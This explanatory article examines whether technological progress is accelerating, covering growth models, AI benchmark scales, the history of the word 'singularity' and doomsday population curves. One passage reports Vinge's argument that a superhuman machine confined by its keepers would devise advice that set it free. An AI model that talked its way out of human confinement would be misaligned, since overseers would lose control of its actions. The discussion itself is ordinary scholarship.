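# The technological singularity and AI hype cycles: is progress accelerating?

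## The two claims, and how growth is measured

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technical change becomes so fast or so alien that life as we know it cannot continue. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s. Most versions now centre on artificial intelligence (AI), because a machine able to design better machines might speed up its own improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

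Over the same decades, funding, jobs and press attention for AI research have risen and fallen more than once. Researchers call the worst of the declines AI winters. This history gives people some reason to suspect that talk of accelerating progress is just another period of hype, and that only the hype cycles are getting faster.

The first claim, acceleration, is that the growth rate of technical capability is rising. One can test it by choosing a measure of capability, calculating its percentage growth over successive periods of equal length, and checking whether the percentages rise. If they stay level or fall, the claim fails, however large they are.

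The shortening claim is that each wave of AI enthusiasm gives way to disappointment sooner than the last. A version of it appears in The Next Web's *The AI hype cycle will slow down. What's next decides the winners*, which describes market cycles as "compressing into a fraction of their historical duration". Testing the claim requires dating the start of every wave's rise and fall by the same rule. Melton, Axsen and Sperling (2016) offer such a rule in *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation*. They define hype as a period in which both the number of articles about a technology and the share of positive judgements in them grow, and they applied this definition to New York Times coverage of alternatives to petrol cars from 1980 to 2013. Hype in this sense includes high expectations that could turn out to be right.

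Neither claim implies the other. If a technology's capability grows by 10% a year in one decade, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, while its waves of enthusiasm last twelve years, then eight, then five, both claims hold. If the growth figures are the same but every wave lasts ten years, capability accelerates but the waves don't shorten. Waves could also shorten while the growth rate stays constant. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes a constant growth rate of about 41% a year, but newspapers could still lose interest in each new chip-based gadget sooner than in the one before.

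American alternative-fuel cars come close to a real example of neither claim holding. Melton and colleagues date enthusiasm for electric cars from 1990 to about 1996, for hydrogen from about 1999 to 2008, and for biofuels from 2004 to 2008. These periods lasted roughly six, nine and four years, so they did not steadily shorten. Fossil fuels still supplied about 95% of transport energy at the end of them. Market uptake is only a stand-in for technical capability, but it shows no sign of acceleration here.

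### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gets all three kinds of growth from a single equation, dA/dt = kAʳ. The left side is the amount a quantity A gains per unit of time, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly that gain depends on the current size of A. With r = 0, A gains the same amount every year, so growth is linear. With r = 1, the gain is proportional to A, so A grows by the same percentage every year and growth is exponential. With r above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Doubling A more than doubles the gain, so the percentage rises as A grows, and the formula gives an infinite value on a finite date. Mathematicians call that date a singularity or a pole. "Pole" is the safer word because it avoids confusing a property of the formula with a break in history.

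In the table each quantity starts at 1 and takes eight years to double for the first time.

| Form | Yearly gain | Growth rate | First four doublings (years) | Value after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | the same amount | falls | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 2.9 |
| Exponential | the same percentage | constant | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 3.7 |
| Hyperbolic | a percentage that rises with the quantity | rises | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 16 |

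The hyperbolic row comes from the formula x = k/(T − t), where t is the present and T is the date of the pole. With 16 years left, x equals k/16. It reaches k/8 when 8 years are left, so the first doubling takes 8 years. The next three take 4 years, 2 years and 1 year, because each doubling takes half the remaining time. The last year therefore contains infinitely many doublings, which take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, adding up to one year. The growth rate at any moment is 1/(T − t), which is 6.25% a year with 16 years left, 12.5% with 8 and 100% with 1.

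The formula's best-known use, which *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* cites, is a 1960 extrapolation in which world population becomes infinite in 2026. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied the same arithmetic to AI in 1985. In Ord's retelling of the model, AI researchers run on chips that they improve. Chip speed first doubles after two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The intervals keep halving, and chip speed becomes infinite after four years.

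Hyperbolic growth does not need an event to set off its rapid phase, but people are tempted to look for one because a hyperbola on an ordinary chart looks flat for a long time and then explosive. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) plots the growth rate of a hyperbola and shows that it climbs smoothly, with no date at which slow growth turns into fast growth.

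Ord doubts that any researcher in the field expects growth to actually become infinite, and treats a pole as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before that date. Evidence for the acceleration claim is also not yet evidence of a pole, because a growth rate can keep rising without leading to one. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite on every date.

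### Steep, straight and S-shaped curves

Exponential growth speeds up in the ordinary sense, because the amounts it adds get bigger. A quantity that runs 1, 2, 4, 8 gains 1, then 2, then 4. But its percentage growth is constant, and the acceleration claim is about percentage growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months, or growth of over 200% a year. That is much faster than the 41% a year of Moore's law, but it is still a constant rate. Acceleration would mean that the doubling time shrank, for example from seven months to four.

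A logarithmic axis makes the difference visible. Equal distances on it represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year therefore appears as a straight line whose slope is its growth rate. The line bends upward if growth is accelerating and downward if it is slowing. Readers cannot reliably tell exponentials from hyperbolas by eye on an ordinary axis, where both curve upward, but on a logarithmic axis only the hyperbola still bends.

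Growth that has a ceiling usually follows an S-shaped curve. The standard equation is exponential growth multiplied by a factor that shrinks as A approaches the ceiling: dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling and k is the proportional growth rate without one. The proportional growth rate is 99% of k when A is at 1% of the ceiling, 90% of k at 10%, and half of k at the halfway mark, which is the inflection point. With ordinary measurement error, data from near the bottom of the curve will therefore look exponential.

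*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had found exponential growth in task length and had put any inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for fifteen leading models from 2019 to late 2025, and got an inflection on 6 June 2025, which had already passed. They concede that data alone cannot rule out either reading. Their method also matters, because they minimised squared errors in the raw task lengths, which lets the few longest and latest values dominate, whereas METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms. Later results also fit poorly with a curve past its inflection, after which gains should shrink. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, gives task lengths for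 two Anthropic models that were not in their data: 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6.

The more durable part of the paper is a theorem. Ge and colleagues proved that the product of several S-curves, each taking off as the one before levels out, can look exponential until the last curve passes its inflection point, after which the product flattens. In their reading, bigger models supplied one S-curve for AI, and training models to reason step by step supplied the next. A long straight line on a logarithmic axis may therefore come from successive inventions, and may last only as long as new ones arrive.

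### Scales without natural units

Percentage growth makes sense only for a quantity with a true zero. *General capability* illustrates this with temperature. The increase from one degree Celsius to two is the same as from two to three, but two degrees is not twice as hot as one. Such ratios require a scale that starts at absolute zero, such as Kelvin. Money and transistor counts have true zeros, but most AI indexes do not. An index that runs 100, 110, 120 has grown by 10% and then by 9%. Subtracting 90 from every score turns the same progress into 10, 20, 30, which is growth of 100% and then 50%. For an index like this, acceleration can only mean a rise in the points gained per year.

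Whether progress is accelerating can depend on how the scale spaces its points. Suppose the best system scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16. The ranking is unchanged, but the yearly gains are now 3, 5 and 7, so steady progress has become acceleration. The strength of real chess programs has risen roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, so writers have called their progress linear. But as Ord points out, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, one whose ratios give the odds of winning. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially, and there is no obvious fact about which description is right.

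General measures of AI have the same difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale covering 179 models. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and predicts test scores from the gap between the two. Adding a constant to all the numbers leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale, provided the slopes relating gaps to scores shrink to match. The paper therefore has to choose one benchmark to set at zero. On the resulting scale, the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, in a straight line. The capability number also tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. A gain of 0.55 units thus corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long, so the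 same progress appears as a straight line on the capability scale and as an upward curve on a chart of time horizons.

Epoch AI, the research group that publishes a rescaled version of this measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index, says that the index's absolute values are meaningless in isolation but that a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. *General capability* disputes this. The spacing of the scores depends on the assumption that every benchmark responds to rising capability along a curve of the same shape, and benchmark designers keep building new tests around the models available at the time, so a change in slope could come from the tests. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* applies the concern to a single test, FrontierMath, which has 300 hard mathematics problems. A sudden rise of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, but the score doesn't show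 whether better training improved mathematical ability broadly or one new skill made 60 similar problems solvable.

Time horizons are at least measured in minutes, which have a true zero. But it is misleading to treat minutes as amounts of capability, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* does when it converts a seven-month doubling time into systems "over three times more capable each year". By that reasoning, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which added 426 minutes to a time horizon of 293, was a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI. A finding of acceleration always applies to a particular scale, and it is most convincing when the scale's units mean something by themselves.

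### Inputs, capability, output and attention

Much of the argument about whether AI is accelerating conflates four things that can change at different rates. One is inputs, meaning the money, researchers and computing power used to develop AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give a tenfold yearly rise in what the paper calls effective compute. On these figures, growth is fast but its rate is steady.

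Rising budgets alone cannot settle whether progress is accelerating, because that also depends on how much capability improves as inputs grow. If each further step in capability needs several times more computing power than the last, exponential growth in inputs produces only linear progress. Capability would also grow exponentially if it rose in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues leave open both outcomes and anything in between.

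Economic output is a further step away, because somebody has to buy and use the technology. Hydrogen cars show how large that gap can be. According to Melton and colleagues, American government funding for hydrogen and fuel cells rose from $65 million a year in 2000 to $330 million in 2007. The large carmakers presented about fifteen prototypes a year from 1999 to 2003, and New York Times coverage rose from less than one article a year in the 1990s to eleven in 2003. Yet by 2013 virtually no hydrogen cars had reached the market.

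Public attention can speed up for reasons that have nothing to do with any technology. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) tracked the fifty most used hashtags on Twitter and found that a hashtag stayed in that group for 17.5 hours on average in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics also rose and fell more steeply in books, cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments, while the height of the peaks stayed much the same. They attribute this to people producing and consuming ever more content, which uses up the limited attention for each topic sooner. This could shorten waves of media enthusiasm for AI even if the pace of the research had not changed. It may not affect AI researchers themselves, because the study found negligible change in how steeply attention rose and fell in citations of scientific papers and visits to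 Wikipedia pages.

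## What "singularity" has meant since the 1950s

The writers who gave "singularity" its technological meaning seldom said which quantity they expected to accelerate, and some cared little about acceleration. They agreed that something would end the world as people know it, but disagreed about what.

### The texts from Ulam to Kurzweil

The first known use of "singularity" for technology is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by his fellow mathematician Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled talking with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not continue in their known form.

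Ulam gave the subject only that one sentence, just after quoting von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science altogether. He did not date the conversation, separate von Neumann's words from his own, give an argument or mention intelligent machines. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term. Near a pole, which is another kind of singularity, a function grows towards infinity in an orderly way, whereas near an essential singularity its values come arbitrarily close to every number. An essential singularity would therefore suit an unpredictable future better than a fast-changing one, but Ulam doesn't say whether either man meant the phrase in the mathematical sense.

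I. J. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make, if it were docile enough to tell them how to control it. In a passage that organism.earth reproduces, he added that human survival depended on building it early. Good did not call this a singularity. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the concept, which is right only if the word means an intelligence explosion.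 His argument does not depend on technological progress having accelerated in the past.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence, first on a panel in 1982 and then in a column for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, compares the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, where space-time becomes impenetrable. As evidence, Vinge argued that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

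Ten years later, Vinge (1993) turned this into a forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. All but the biological route depended mainly on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the new minds to then drive progress and create still more intelligent minds on a shorter timescale. He compared this jump to the rise of humans. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster.

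Some of Vinge's own evidence shows that he may have relied too heavily on the hardware trend. He described a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about how far the largest computers fell short of the human brain. Some put the gap at a factor of no more than 1,000, while others suspected it might be as large as ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap takes about 20 years to close and the larger about 66, long after 2030. Vinge accepted that if the larger estimate was right, the singularity might never come. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips.

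Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded an institute for research on advanced AI, took the idea of unpredictability further. When Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay *Staring Into The Singularity* on a mailing list, he promised to make clear the "utter incomprehensibility" of minds smarter than human. In *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, the blogger Papworth (2005) quoted the essay's opening as it then stood. That opening used the arithmetic of Solomonoff's model, in which each doubling of AI researchers' speed takes half as long as the last, and put the singularity at 2021.

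Two years after publishing this passage, Yudkowsky told critics that it illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible course of events, since nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever. The essay's deeper problem is that it urged people to reach the singularity as fast as possible while calling discussion of life afterward futile. If nobody can know anything about that life, nobody has grounds for thinking it will be good.

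The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He defined the singularity as a future period in which technical change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He based his prediction on long-run charts of exponential growth, especially in computing. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his two best-known dates. He expects AI to be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Unlike Vinge, who expected the human era to end, Kurzweil expected people to be part of what followed. In the first chapter of the 2005 book, which the Kurzweil Library hosts, he promised that "our mortality will be in our own hands".

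*Machines of Loving Grace* explains the name with a mathematical function that shoots off towards infinity. But Kurzweil's curves are exponential, so they do not reach infinity in 2045. His date is when his extrapolation passes a level he considers high enough to count as a transformation.

### Three senses and how they come apart

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

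| Sense | Core claim | Bolder claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Prediction horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | The world after their arrival is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
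| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, until progress nears physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky observed, but the bolder claims conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is predicting a world that Vinge considered unforeseeable. They are also assuming that chips will keep improving at the pace of human engineers, which an intelligence explosion would exceed. If Kurzweil's smooth curves held throughout, they would therefore be evidence against the other two schools.

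Absolute unpredictability is the hardest of the bolder claims to defend. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, arguing that a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it will move. But a weak player who can't predict any of its moves can still expect to lose. Vinge himself made forecasts of this kind, arguing, for example, that superhuman machines would escape any physical confinement.

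Even the core claims do not have to be true together. Suppose that computing power per dollar grows by 40% a year in one decade, 60% in the next and 90% in the one after, because governments keep training more engineers, and that engineers forecast these rates correctly. Change is then accelerating, but it is predictable and no machine is improving itself. In *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) held part of this view. He expected technical change to become effectively instantaneous by human standards within 20 to 140 years, but he rejected the idea that later events must be incomprehensible.

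Slow change can also be unpredictable. In his 1998 reply, Yudkowsky asked whether a sceptic would accept that the world might become unknowable to people today if the change took a million years. The rise of humans, Vinge's favourite analogy, is close to a real example. It was very slow by the standards of any creature living through it, but no ape could have expected cities or antibiotics from its own experience.

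An intelligence explosion could take place in a stagnant economy. Vinge discussed a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to confine superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. If the owners of such a machine sealed it in a laboratory and released nothing, it could redesign itself every month and become far more capable while the economy outside did not grow and life there stayed as predictable as before. Vinge thought confinement would fail in practice, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have ample time to devise advice that set it free. But even without confinement, a self-improving machine might design thousands of drugs that then wait years for clinical trials and factories. Flat economic statistics are therefore evidence against a general acceleration of technology, but they cannot rule out an intelligence explosion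 whose products have not yet reached the market.

### How the meaning loosened

The Extropians, a group of technological optimists who wanted to extend human life and abilities, were the idea's first organised following. One of them, Mark Potts, introduced the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept. The Extropians' FAQ defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. This is the inflection point of an S-curve, which never goes to infinity. Yudkowsky objected that this is only a definition, with no argument for why the moment should matter.

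In a letter to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal in March 2000, Yudkowsky complained that people were confusing Vinge's idea of the singularity with any futuristic chart that reaches infinity, including the curve of world population, which has nothing to do with smarter minds. Writers had been loosening the term since at least 1989, when a story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine Analog described a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up, a description that doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

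Yudkowsky tried to turn interest in the singularity into a cause. *The Singularitarian Principles*, dated January 2000, reserved the name "Singularitarian" for people who worked to bring the singularity about and regarded it as a beneficial and entirely non-mystical event. That July he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to hasten the singularity. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that high intelligence would automatically bring benevolence, and he turned to the problem of making advanced AI safe. He has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

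In 2009, Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University, an unaccredited institute that opened at a NASA research centre in California. It teaches executives and graduates to apply "exponential technologies" to the world's problems, which they can do without expecting superhuman machines or even acceleration.

The leaders of AI companies adopted the word "singularity" in 2025. In January Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that the world was "near the singularity; unclear which side". His June essay *The Gentle Singularity* said that humanity had already passed the event horizon and that the takeoff had begun. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return, and a traveller crossing a very large one would notice nothing unusual. The metaphor therefore allows the singularity to be under way without visibly changing daily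 life. Altman also predicted which abilities AI systems and robots would gain in 2026 and 2027, whereas Vinge had used the black hole to describe a future that could not be predicted.

More such announcements followed in 2026. Altman said in July that "we are now in the singularity", but he also called the transition part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. Elon Musk declared the same month that the singularity had arrived. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more cautiously of "the foothills of the singularity".

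No one can check these statements until the speakers say which sense of "singularity" they mean. Von Neumann's singularity has arrived if human affairs can no longer continue in their familiar form. Vinge's requires greater-than-human minds to be driving progress, and Good's requires machines that design better machines. Taken literally, "one crazy exponential" describes very fast progress at a steady rate, which could occur without any of the three having happened.

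### The comparison with religion

The word's loose use has helped critics who regard the singularity as a religious hope expressed in technical terms. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the case in most detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found a flawed present, a perfected world that will soon replace it, and a promise that people will enter that world in better bodies, which for Kurzweil and Moravec are machines that hold human minds. The science journalist John Horgan had called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" in 2008, and borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". His later interview in Scientific American, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet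 Goblins*, opens by comparing Yudkowsky's beliefs with a geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus.

The comparison fits some of the texts well. Kurzweil offered control over death, and Yudkowsky's 1996 essay included an "Interim Meaning of Life". It fits Vinge less well, because he expected no salvation, named human extinction as one possible outcome, and wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away.

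Defenders reply that a belief's resemblance to religion has no bearing on its truth. A physicist who warned in 1944 of a bomb that could destroy a city would have sounded like a prophet foretelling fire from the sky, but anyone with the training could check the physicist's calculations. Kurzweil similarly answers that his forecasts rest on data about computing. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people who dismiss the singularity as "geek religion" have usually not encountered any of the three theses, so their dismissal refutes none of them.

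This reply holds for the arguments themselves, but it works less well for readers who cannot judge them and have to rely on the confidence of the people making them. If someone would hope for the singularity whatever the evidence, because it offers an escape from death, their confidence is weak evidence that it is coming. Critics can address this by examining the forecasts themselves, without diagnosing anyone's motives. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's 2005 book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that superintelligent machines and uploaded minds might exist in a century. But he thought them less likely than Kurzweil's readers supposed, and no reason to neglect war, poverty or climate change in the meantime.

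## Population and output curves that reach infinity on a date

Others predicted a singularity from historical data before Kurzweil did. Since 1960, several researchers have fitted curves to thousands of years of population or economic output and found that the curves reach infinity in the twenty-first century. The first of the population curves reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed. Population and output can be counted, unlike the historical milestones that other writers have used for the same purpose.

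### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday*, a short paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in Science in 1960, starts from the way biologists model animal populations. Animals in a limited space, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, compete for food, so each one leaves fewer surviving offspring as numbers rise, and the population follows an S-shaped curve. The paper suggests that people may differ because they can communicate and so form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole population acts as a single player in a game against nature. If a larger coalition plays that game better, growth per person rises with numbers instead of falling.

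In the simplest version, growth per person is proportional to the population N, so dN/dt = aN², which is Ord's equation with r = 2. Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, T, when N becomes infinite. The solution is N = 1/(a(T − t)), the same kind of hyperbola as in Solomonoff's model, so the growth rate at time t is again 1/(T − t).

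Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a slightly more general curve, N = K/(T − t)ᵏ, to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit had k = 0.990, almost exactly the k = 1 of the simple version, with K = 179 billion and T = 2026.87. The typical error was about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula does less well when run backwards, placing the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

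The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke. The error on T was plus or minus five and a half years, so the data could not identify the year, let alone the day. But the decimal .87 does fall in mid-November, and *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointing out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the formula with what happened. The real figures for 1960 and 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the growth rates beside them are averages for the 1960s and the 1980s. The 2026 figures are United Nations projections reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

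| Start of year | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, real | Population, formula | Population, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2026 | 115% | 0.8% | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's population figures stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Its growth rates went wrong much sooner. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that growth peaked at just over 2% in 1963. The formula's rate kept climbing and overtook the real one by the mid-1970s. Its population totals stayed fairly accurate for nearly two more decades only because they had been about a tenth too low and took that long to catch up. The acceleration claim is about growth rates, and checking those would have revealed the failure sooner than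 checking the totals.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts today's global birth rate at roughly half its 1960 level. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

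Cohen complains that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing smaller families. This is a little unfair, because the paper recommended smaller families. It called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would roughly halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to just above two children, and warned that setting one up would be extraordinarily difficult. Birth rates have since fallen by about half, and in most countries this happened without any such mechanism.

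Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the equation paper with von Foerster, who meant it as a tongue-in-cheek argument for doing something about population growth. That paper's subtitle supports this reading, since the population approaches infinity only on the condition that it grows as it has for two millennia. But part of the forecast was serious. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would for at least three more, so their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" before they starved.

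### More people, more ideas

The doomsday paper offered little explanation of how a bigger coalition speeds up growth, but the economist Kremer supplied one. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, regardless of the population's size. An invention takes the same resources to make however many people use it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many useful ideas, and technology improves at twice the percentage rate.

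His other assumption came from Thomas Malthus. When food is plentiful, more children survive, so better technology soon produces a larger population and leaves incomes where they were. How much larger depends on how scarce land is. If land has a one-third share in production, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. The population's growth rate is then proportional to the rate of technological progress, which is itself proportional to population. This gives dN/dt = aN² again, but from assumptions one can test separately.

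Kremer compared population with its growth rate in 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people went with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, whereas the two should have been unrelated if technology had advanced at a pace independent of population. The fitted line also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. The test is weakened by the many other things that rose along with population, but Kremer answered that few of them rose fast enough to explain the pattern. The calendar year, for example, explains almost none of it.

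Kremer's test on isolated regions avoids this problem because it compares different places at the same date. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the largest had the most potential inventors and should have advanced fastest. The last column shows the population density that his equation gives for 1500, after he set its one free constant to match the Old World.

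| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | People per km², model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | not given |

In 1500, five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars but were behind the Old World. Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that the probability of the five regions falling into this order by chance was 1 in 120.

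That calculation treats every order as equally likely. A large region has other advantages besides more inventors, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so size could produce the same ranking without Kremer's mechanism. The model also fits the actual numbers less well than the ranking. It predicts about a sixth of the Americas' real density, and it matches the Old World only if population speeds up growth about six times as strongly as it did in Kremer's own comparison of the 37 periods. He suggested that poor estimates for 10,000 BC and differences in land quality might account for some of this.

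Unlike von Foerster, Kremer wrote after population growth had begun to slow, and his full model allows for this slowdown. People can have children only so fast, so as technology speeds up, it eventually outpaces population and incomes begin to rise. Above some level of income, parents choose smaller families. Rising incomes, rather than overcrowding, therefore slow population growth and keep the population from following the doomsday curve to infinity.

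### One smooth curve or separate jumps

Growth can also speed up without following a hyperbola. Suppose a small part of an economy doubles every ten years while the rest doubles every thousand. Total growth looks slow for a long time, then rises as the fast part becomes most of the economy, and levels off at the faster rate.

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) models world output since two million BC as a series of exponential growth phases. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years, while the industrial economy is on its way to doubling every 6.3 years. This version had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. It fits better partly because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three.

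Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times faster than the mode of growth before it. Hanson calculated that if another mode repeated that jump, the world economy would double roughly every two weeks. He thought this might happen within a century. The estimate is based on a handful of past transitions, and the same reasoning worked poorly for timing. If the industrial mode had ended after as much growth as hunting or farming produced, the next one would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

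*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), adds random shocks to the hyperbolic model of growth. The growth rate still tends to rise with the size of the world economy, but each shock pushes output up or down and so changes the base for all later growth. A plague can delay the take-off by centuries, and a lucky run of inventions can bring it forward. In one simulated history, output reached infinity before 3000 BC, while in others it had not done so by AD 5000.

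Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and ran it forward thousands of times. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. In the model, the chance that output would never explode was one in 10⁶⁹. That much certainty about the economy is unjustified, and Roodman doesn't claim it. The figures account for the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fit, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

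His own checks suggest that the model is at least incomplete. He fitted it to the data before a given date, simulated the next step many times, and compared real output with the results. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, so the industrial take-off was more abrupt than the model predicts. All four data points since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. Without the random shocks, a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6% a year in 2019. World output grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period. That also counts against Hanson's version, in which the economy should be moving towards doubling every six years.

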